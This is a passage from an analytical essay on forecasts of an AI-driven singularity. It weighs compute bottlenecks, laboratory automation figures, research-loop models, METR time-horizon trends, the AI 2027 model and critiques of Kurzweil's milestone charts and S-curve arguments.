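| 3 | 8x | 3.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 32x | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | about 1,000x | just under 4 | 9 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000x | just under 4 | 14 |
| 30 | about 1,000,000,000x | just under 4 | 19 |

The delay removes the mathematical singularity because growth settles into an exponential with a doubling time of half a year. But a millionfold increase in 14 years, instead of 40 at the old rate, might still be too fast for people to follow. A fixed delay of two years would keep every doubling slower than the ones human engineers had managed. The loop's speed therefore depends heavily on how long its slowest physical step takes and whether the machines can shorten that step.

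Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to 8 years. If the work doubles each time, the machines' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and speed keeps doubling every two years. If the work more than doubles, progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors.

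The AI researcher Eray Özkural made the objection about physical delays in his paper *Godseed* (2014). His projections gave a singularity by 2035 if nothing got in the way, but he expected experiments and manufacturing to slow progress considerably after 2030, so that technology would reach a higher plateau instead.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, illustrates the objection with a simulation in which a program looks for discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. A version that always picked the most promising hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, but needed 902 when each test took 100. Most of that difference follows from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. Intelligence still helped by reducing wasted tests. In the slow setting, a program that recognised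 the best hypothesis 90% of the time finished 8.9 times as fast as one that recognised it 10% of the time.

Luuk accepts that such delays are much shorter for purely digital work. Testing a new algorithm doesn't require a new factory, so the case for rapid acceleration now relies more on software than on chips.

### Whether researchers can do without more computers

In a software-only loop, better algorithms let a laboratory run more or better AI researchers on the computers it already has, and those researchers then find better algorithms. However, the AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

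If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold while the computers for experiments stay the same, the effect depends on how well research labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Nordhaus also used for labour and computers. The table shows how total research effort changes if labour and compute start out equally important and only labour grows.

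| Growth in research labour | Total effort if σ = 0.5 | Total effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 30x |
| 10,000x | just under 2x | about 2,550x |

If σ is below one, research effort soon stops growing, as in Amdahl's law. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that a software-only explosion would then require algorithms to become easier to improve as they got better, so much so that a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above one, a software-only explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

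One estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If a firm responds to such a change by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. This method gave σ = 2.58.

They then counted the experiments near the size of a leading model that a firm could run, instead of the operations it could buy, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because leading models grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive, even compared with wages, while each operation became cheaper.

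The data are too poor to decide between these answers. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm and year, and none measures research compute directly. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, because a press report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, though the two sources may define research differently. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

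AI researchers might also get around a shortage of computers by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithms of the past decade showed much of their advantage only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this problem:

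C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is a model's ability, A is the quality of its algorithms, and T is its training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms do not increase C until the developer buys more computers.

A shortage of human researchers could also limit the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute aside and models how better AI replaces research labour. It distinguishes efficiency, the amount of AI labour from each unit of compute, from capability, which reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so even unlimited AI labour can't make up for the ones that still need people. Running more copies of the same AI would therefore not be enough to keep research accelerating. The share of work that needs people would have to keep shrinking.

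### What laboratories report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their work. The first, second and fourth rows of the table come from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay for Anthropic by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The third is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index from September, and the last comes from OpenAI's July announcement of GPT-5.6.

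| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's newly accepted code that Claude wrote | A few per cent (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Lines of code accepted per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
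| How often Claude beat human researchers at making research decisions | 50% (models of 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used by its own coding AI | Level of early 2026 | 100 times as large (July 2026) |

None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. The first two count code, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that a large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in finished software. The Automation Index comes closer, but Claude "leads" only under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI's figure is better evidence than an opinion, because it shows that the company considers coding AI worth a lot of scarce compute. However, a share that grew a hundredfold must have started at 1% or less.

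On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

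Engineers at Anthropic told the company that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

Tests of research ability give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, recent models have changed how laboratories work more than they have improved at research.

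Anthropic has also looked for a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress and has not found one. This measure is closer to what a singularity forecast needs than any row in the table. But on 2 November the company warned, in a paragraph added to the prospectus for its public share sale, that this may soon change. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company may soon reach what its safety policy calls "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". The warning is based on internal measurements and the company's expectations for its next models. None of its current models has crossed the threshold so far, though the company is still evaluating the data.

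IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), which translates the paragraph into Chinese, includes Anthropic's admission that it once failed to notice a large increase in its research speed until later, and that this could happen again. An earlier finding of no acceleration is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic also says it doesn't intend to let Claude design new models entirely by itself without effective human supervision. If it keeps to this, it will be choosing to keep people as one of the slow steps in the loop.

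A company has to warn investors about risks in its prospectus, but it also uses the document to sell shares, and IT之家 notes that sceptics may see the paragraph as promotion. Self-improvement is also central to what Anthropic is selling. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus as saying that the company's main plan is to "close the loop", and that its rivals will beat it if it fails to do so.

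### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. By a self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI would improve faster and faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model this happens if

r · u · c > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. The variable u is the effect of a more capable AI on research effort, and c is the effect of better algorithms on the AI's ability. Ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score.

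They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Data on past models put c at about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if u is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

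Nobody has measured u directly, so the estimate relies on the engineers' reports. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. If productivity has quadrupled since then, the gain is about 9% per point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold to reach the threshold.

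This result depends on the value of r. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, counting every stage of training, is 10x a year instead of 3x. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, so a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough to reach it. If productivity has only doubled, the gain is about 4% a point, which is still below the threshold. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, given how much more compute OpenAI devotes to coding AI, and that would lower r. The estimate is therefore too rough to rule out that the loop is already close to the threshold.

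Cunningham and colleagues expect u to rise because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. But they also describe how an early acceleration could fade. If a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them a hundred times cheaper, the whole run still costs just over half as much as before, and further savings in that stage make almost no difference. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

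Forecasters gave such an acceleration a fairly low probability. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in compute, adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because such a system might still improve its successors slowly.

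### How customers pay for the research loop

A laboratory that needs more compute to keep improving its models also needs money, most of which must eventually come from customers. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a larger version of their model. In it, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the computers and data that make AI more capable still. This requires some people and firms to adopt AI, but it doesn't require growth in the wider economy.

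Anthropic's prospectus shows how quickly this money has been growing. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times as much as in 2024. Amodei's figure of around $10 billion for 2025 was therefore probably an annual rate based on the year's last weeks. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and thezvi gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. The 2026 figures may be revised, because companies' figures for part of a year are usually unaudited.

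The third-quarter figure was 45% higher than the previous quarter's, which implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Quarterly growth had therefore slowed from nearly 150% to 45%, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but thezvi attributes most of this to an accounting charge caused by the rising value of its shares. Cash flow for the period was positive, at $3.9 billion.

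Compute bills are growing too. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available, which it expects in December. Payments to this one supplier would equal more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It has also promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. thezvi puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion, presumably because the totals include different contracts. Private companies now make commitments on the scale of a very large nation, which Özkural argued in 2014 was the only kind of funder that could support a rapid technological takeoff.

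Investors can fund AI research for a while before customers do. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment, and thezvi reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. So for several years, the loop may depend more on whether investors expect wide adoption than on whether it happens.

The revenue can also come from a small number of customers. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic. If SpaceX is one of them, part of that revenue comes from a company that also sells Anthropic its compute. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* adds that many large customers have no long-term contract, so this income could disappear quickly. For wider growth, Anthropic relies on individuals who like Claude and persuade their employers to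 buy it, which is the ordinary adoption that the surveys measure.

A few heavy users can't fund the growth of compute indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If prices fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, as Cotra assumed, spending has to grow about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $67 billion a year. If it grew 2.5-fold each year, it would pass $1 trillion in three years and reach about $6.5 trillion in five, roughly a fifth of American output today. No company could earn that much unless most of the economy used its products heavily.

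The larger model also gives a rough estimate of how much customers would have to contribute to an acceleration. With the fourfold gain in productivity and an r of 1, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the loops that run through money would have to supply the other 0.44. For that, developers' revenue would have to rise by about 7% for each point on the capabilities index, or by less if extra compute also speeds up experiments. Revenue would just meet this condition if it tripled while the index rose by 15 points and better models caused all of the growth. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this part of their model, and they expect the loops through money to be slower than the research loop.

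Opposition to data centres can also slow the growth of compute, even when developers have the money. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. People who never use AI can therefore affect how fast it develops.

### Dates if compute grows more slowly

Forecasters who expect compute to grow more slowly get later dates, but how much later depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table below starts from Crox's yearly growth rates of 3.6-fold for training compute and 3-fold for algorithms. If spending stopped growing and only cheaper chips added compute, training compute would grow about 1.3-fold a year. Algorithms might keep improving at the same rate, or they might improve more slowly because researchers had fewer computers for experiments. The last column assumes half as many doublings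 in algorithmic efficiency each year, or growth of about 1.7-fold.

| Combined gain needed for a milestone | Present growth | Compute slows | Compute and algorithms slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000x | 2.9 years | 5.1 years | 8.5 years |
| 1,000,000x | 5.8 years | 10.2 years | 17 years |

These dates assume that the slowdown begins immediately. If it began in three years, when money or electricity might run short, the thousandfold milestone would not be delayed. The millionfold milestone would take about eight years if only compute slowed and about eleven if algorithms slowed too. Forecasts of human-level AI within two or three years therefore depend little on whether customers keep paying for more computers, while later dates depend on it heavily. The main exception is a research loop that can sustain itself without more compute. Algorithms would then improve faster after spending levelled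 off, and the last two columns would overstate the delay.

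## How the choice of data and curve changes the forecast

The growth rates behind those dates come from 2020 to 2025, and other years would have given different rates. A forecaster also chooses which quantity to measure and which curve to extend, and anyone charting the whole of history has to choose which events to count. Any one of these choices can determine whether the forecast shows a singularity.

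### Kurzweil's milestone chart

One of the best-known charts in *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil called *Countdown to Singularity*, plots events rather than processor speeds, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Early events are hundreds of millions of years apart, and the latest ones only decades.

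After seeing Kurzweil's historical charts in a talk, Lanier (2000) asked in *Postscript Re* whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking points that fitted the curve he wanted. A pessimist could pick Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and a run of unlucky Mars missions, and show space exploration winding down. An idealist of the 1960s could have picked the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and women's liberation, and forecast a moral singularity for about 1969. Lanier thought the trends were real, but that other processes had interrupted or absorbed them.

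The biologist PZ Myers attacked the early part of Kurzweil's chart, which counts steps in human ancestry, the appearance of mammals, primates and humans, as successive innovations. Someone could pick similar branching points from the ancestry of cows, and a chart of them would also seem to head toward a singularity for the first few billion years. World of Weird Things' *Ray Kurzweil’s Exponential Mythology* (2009) objects to the recent part, which includes printing and the personal computer but leaves out art and spaceflight.

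Kurzweil told Lanier that adding more points only made his exponential trends clearer. He argued, for example, that nobody will find a calculating machine from 1901 that gives better value than one from 2001. That is a good answer for computers, which anyone can compare by price and speed, but milestones have no such common measure.

He gave a better answer in his book, where he plotted fifteen lists of key events from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about many events, but together they show the same crowding towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected this material for his own research, is less sure of it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) writes that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One had come to him without dates,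 which he filled in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses.

Independent lists can also share a bias. A 2006 blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, argues that lists made from the viewpoint of the present automatically show acceleration. Suppose important events had always happened at a constant rate, but people remember three from the past century, three from the 900 years before that, and three from the 9,000 years before that. Their list would show history speeding up, and it would form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

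The lists look much like this. Modis merged their 302 events into 28 milestones. Between a hundred years ago and a billion years ago, every tenfold step back in time contains two to four of them. Real acceleration could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the lists which explanation is right. Modis suggests that the crowding of recent milestones may be a matter of perception. Someone told him to add Facebook as a milestone equal to the internet, but he doubted that Thomas Edison or people a thousand years from now would agree.

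### Why the chart always points to the present

Kurzweil's trend line for major inventions stops about thirty years before he published it. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's argument, including the forecast of intelligent machines, and wanted to know what had gone wrong.

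In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly explained why a chart of accelerating events puts the singularity at the date the chart is drawn. The chart measures time backwards from that date, which is infinitely far away on a logarithmic axis because dividing the remaining years by ten never brings them to zero. Suppose the events happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, so that each interval is half as long as the one before. Continuing this hyperbolic trend adds infinitely many events, all before the present. Kelly argued that someone like Benjamin Franklin, drawing the chart in 1800, would have placed the singularity in 1800.

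Modis's milestones allow a rough check. The last one before 1800 combines the industrial, American and French revolutions and has an average date of about 1777. The three intervals before it are 997, 901 and 316 years, and by 1800 another 23 years had passed. An observer in 1800 would therefore have seen milestones getting closer together towards the present, and would probably have added recent events that nobody now remembers.

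Kurzweil agreed in an email to Drum that nobody should extend the line on the milestone chart, and repeated this to Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006). He offered the chart only as evidence that change had accelerated in the past. A forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and even then has to show that the growth will not run into a limit. Kurzweil pointed to his figures on how fast people adopted new inventions as a chart that one could extend, but these depend heavily on the start dates he chose.

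He also rejected Kelly's broader claim that a singularity is always near on any exponential curve. He uses "singularity" to mean a horizon that is hard to see past, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. The later doubling from 10 million to 20 million looks identical on a logarithmic chart, but it changed far more people's lives. This is a fair reply to Kelly, though the date still depends on choosing the right level on the curve.

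### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis rejects the curve as well as the data. He holds that all natural growth follows S-curves, because growth depends on how much has already happened and how much room is left. Demand can limit growth, as physics can. People no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, and he expects them to lose interest in computing power long before it reaches the levels Kurzweil forecasts.

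An S-curve and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart at first. When the S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential curve that matches its beginning is too high by p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value.

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential overshoots |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

With ordinary measurement errors, nobody could distinguish an S-curve from an exponential until the S-curve had passed about a tenth of its ceiling. A ceiling a thousand times higher would add ten doublings before the midpoint, but the start of the curve would look the same.

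*The Economist* joked about this problem in March 2006, shortly after Gillette introduced a five-bladed razor. It plotted the number of blades on a razor since the single-bladed safety razor of 1903. The second blade came about seventy years after the first, and the fifth only a few years after the fourth. With five data points, the magazine could not tell which curve the trend followed. A power law predicted a 14-bladed razor in 2100, while a hyperbolic curve predicted an infinite number of blades within a few years; twenty years later, the Korean company Dorco sells a razor with seven.

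Modis tries to make up for the missing ceiling with a rule of thumb. He argues that growth has no serious effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its final level, so anything already changing society can grow only another seven- to fourteenfold, which is too little for a singularity. But this rule assumes what he needs to prove, because a technology could transform society at a thousandth of its ceiling if the ceiling were high enough.

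He applied the rule to Moore's law and expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's largest processor that year, which he used to support his curve, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max chip of 2023 has 92 billion, which is closer to the 140 billion or so that doubling every two years from 2012 would have given. The comparison is slightly unfair because the M3 Max includes a graphics processor.

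Kurzweil expects a new S-curve to take over from each old one, as has happened in computing with electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Modis answers that such a series of S-curves is part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, the individual curves last longest around the middle of the larger one and become shorter as it approaches its ceiling.

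Modis therefore takes ever shorter product cycles as a sign that a technology is nearly exhausted, while Kurzweil takes them as a sign of acceleration. In Modis's example, Microsoft Windows, XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared, and the next two versions lasted little more than half as long, so he expected the line to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then lasted more than six years, a year longer than XP. Neither interpretation follows from the length of the cycles alone.

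Modis also fitted both curves to his milestones. He assumed that they were all equally important and measured importance as the change an event brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, an event soon followed by another must have brought more change per year. The two curves fit the past almost equally well but give very different forecasts.

| Next milestones | Exponential | S-curve |
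|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |

The exponential curve predicted that milestones would be six days apart by 2022 and that change would become infinite less than a year later, but neither happened. The S-curve is still untested, because the first milestone it predicts is seven years away. If historians come to count the AI systems of the early 2020s as a milestone, it will have come more than ten years later than the exponential curve predicted and about ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted.

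Extending a curve into the past can also reveal a doubtful assumption. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, plotted the complexity of genomes against the time when each group of organisms appeared, and found that complexity had doubled about every 376 million years. Extending the line back to a single unit of genetic code gives an origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Sharov and Gordon argue that life came to Earth from elsewhere and that early evolution was, if anything, slower, though most readers would conclude that it was faster. Another measure of complexity they mention gives 5 to 6 billion years, so the choice of measure alone moves the date by about 4 billion years.

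### Which years to include

The same kind of choice affects forecasts for the next few years. METR gives a model tasks that skilled people have also done and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Over 2019–2025 this horizon doubled about every 207 days. Since 2024 it has doubled every 89 days, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026.

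METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and about 7 times to reach a working year (2,000 hours).

| Years used for the trend | Doubling time | Until a working month | Until a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
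| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 23 months | 47 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 30 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |

In a forecast that starts from March 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in January 2027 at the fastest rate and in February 2028 at the slowest. For year-long tasks, the gap between the two forecasts grows to more than two years. The starting figure matters less than the rate. METR found in March that its method had overstated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and correcting an error of that size would delay the forecast by about one month at the fastest rate or two at the slowest. METR also considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long.

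Using only recent data makes sense if the first reasoning models changed the rate in late 2024, because older data would then reflect a rate that no longer holds. But a short period contains fewer models, so a few unusually good ones can make the line much steeper. Later estimates, including those from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, are around four months, between the extremes in the table.

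Modis's population forecasts show how much the choice of period can affect the result. The S-curve he fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion. The one he fitted to the past 2,000 years levels off at 1,750 billion, in about the year 2700. He puts the uncertainty of the higher figure at up to 75%, but even a figure 75% lower would be more than forty times the other. He reconciles the two by supposing that the shorter curve may be one step in a much larger one, so both forecasts remain possible however the population changes this century.

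### The AI 2027 timeline model

A forecaster can also treat the shortening of the doubling time as the trend. The AI Futures Project did this in one of the models behind *AI 2027*. The model started from a horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and extended it to the level at which AI could replace the best programmers. The horizon grew exponentially in one version, while in another, which also received substantial weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

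In June 2025 the physicist who blogs as titotal attacked this second version in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes a time D, all the doublings together take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10D, wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that is 45 months. A horizon of 15 minutes would reach a working month after 28 months. If current AI could manage only 15-second tasks, the horizon would reach a working month after 36 months. Starting with a horizon sixty times shorter therefore delays the forecast by eight months, whereas with steady doublings it would add more than two years. Most of what readers might attribute to the data comes from the assumption about the curve.

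titotal also found that the accelerating curve matched METR's earlier measurements poorly, and that parts of the published description did not match the computer code. Several other curves fitted the data about as well and gave very different dates. titotal thought that so elaborate a model gave a misleading impression of rigour when the evidence consisted of about a dozen points.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, thanked titotal and corrected several mistakes, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that can do everything people can do has no limit on the length of its tasks, so its horizon must become infinite at some date, which can't happen on an exponential curve. He also expected each doubling to require fewer new skills, since someone who can manage a one-month project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one. These arguments support eventual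 acceleration, but they don't justify the 10% figure. At the end of 2025 the group published a new model that put full automation of coding several years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

The faster doubling METR has measured since 2024 fits Lifland's curve better than a fixed doubling time of seven months. It would also fit a single change from one fixed doubling time to a shorter one. Two years of data are too few to tell which is right, and only Lifland's curve leads to an infinite horizon.

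### When extrapolation has worked

Trend extrapolation has a better record than the milestone chart might suggest. In their 2016 paper *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* the economists J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested it on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from chemicals and electronic parts to solar panels. For each technology, they repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the few years of data before it, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

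They assumed that the logarithm of cost falls by a fixed average amount each year, plus a random shock. If the typical size of a shock is K, a forecast that looks τ years ahead and uses m years of data has an average squared error of

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. With two years of data and a ten-year forecast, the second term is five times as large as the first. Farmer and Lafond also allowed shocks to carry over from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger. The errors in their tests grew roughly as this theory predicts.

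This result supports Kurzweil's confidence in the price of computing, which has a long history and small shocks compared with its trend. It gives less support for extending METR's figures since 2024 by a decade. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies that had shown no clear improvement, so their tests show how reliable a trend is once a technology has one, but not how often new technologies will develop one.

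Their forecasts also predicted later costs of a thing from its own past costs. Singularity forecasts usually predict one quantity from another, such as intelligence from operations per second, and the crossing-date formula assumes that the two are connected. Checking this assumption requires evidence that the two quantities have moved together before and a reason to expect that they will keep doing so.

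Lanier gives an example of a trend that continued without producing the predicted outcome. In 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from work and the government would give each of them a comfortable income. Technology and productivity kept growing, but people went on working. Lanier suggests that the reasons include an unequal distribution of wealth and the influence of the work ethic on law and habit. Kurzweil replied, correctly, that one magazine's mistake does not discredit all forecasts from trends. But the mistake was about the connection between productivity and work, so more accurate productivity figures would not have corrected it.

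A good reason for a trend to continue is that people benefit from it. Lanier compared Kurzweil to a dinosaur who sees his relatives getting bigger and predicts that they will one day touch the moon. Kurzweil answered that larger animals are not always better off, but cheaper computing always gives its owner an advantage. That advantage explains why companies will keep trying to make computing cheaper, but it does not guarantee that they will succeed or that more computing will always produce more intelligence.

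Nordmann criticises a forecast about devices that send signals directly from the brain to a computer. These devices could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts expected them to match speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending the bits took great concentration, and that faster communication would require much more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to brain activity. The enthusiasts had only two data points, but their forecast was not as absurd as he thought. In 2023 two research teams reported brain implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, almost half the speed of ordinary conversation. The gain came from decoding patients' attempts to speak, which required some of the knowledge Nordmann said researchers lacked.

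### The critics' own forecasts

Critics of the singularity also choose which data and curve to use, and some of their forecasts have failed too. In 2005 Modis concluded that the internet rush had ended. He expected use to level off at 72% of Americans and not much above 67% of people in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to reach 33% within ten years. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union put the worldwide share at about 74% in 2025.

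Modis had described his figures as rough and allowed for a new S-curve after a decade of slow growth. That allowance keeps his theory tenable, but he criticises Kurzweil for the same assumption, that a new S-curve follows whenever an old one levels off. If growth can resume on a new curve, the ceiling of the first one isn't an argument against a singularity.

His forecast for the American economy also went wrong, even though it used a curve that fitted the past well. He found that an S-curve with its midpoint around 2013 fitted the history of American output about three times as well as an exponential curve. Yearly increases should then have shrunk after 2013. Instead, inflation-adjusted output grew by about $0.5 trillion a year between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $0.3 trillion a year between 2000 and 2013. The earlier period includes a severe recession, but nothing suggests that 2013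 was a turning point.

He has also had successes. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths in the 1990s, and it did so by about 1995. Some people had feared in 1988 that it would threaten humanity's survival. His explanation, that society unconsciously limits such dangers, is much harder to test than the forecast.

The physicist Jonathan Huebner made the best-known case that innovation is declining. In a 2005 paper he took about 7,200 important developments from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to seven developments a year per billion people, about the same as in 1600. He also found that American patents per person peaked in 1915.

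The decline depends on dividing by population. At Huebner's rate for 2005, 6.5 billion people produce about 45 important developments a year. At the same rate, the roughly 550 million people alive in 1600 would have produced about four. The total is probably more useful for judging how fast the world changes, and Huebner's rate for judging how productive people are. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a blog post, finds that population growth alone could account for the acceleration in Kurzweil's milestones over the past two thousand years, which implies a steady rate per person.

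Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary, the same objection that Lanier had made to Kurzweil's own list. Nordmann's comparison of his life with his grandmother's had the same weakness, since he chose which inventions counted. The patent series has since changed direction. In 2019 Americans received about 500 patents per million people, compared with about 430 in 1915. But patent counts depend on legal habits as well as inventions, and companies now patent many things that nobody would have patented in 1915, so the rise does not show that innovation has recovered. Legal habits also affected the series when it was falling.

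### A dispute about history

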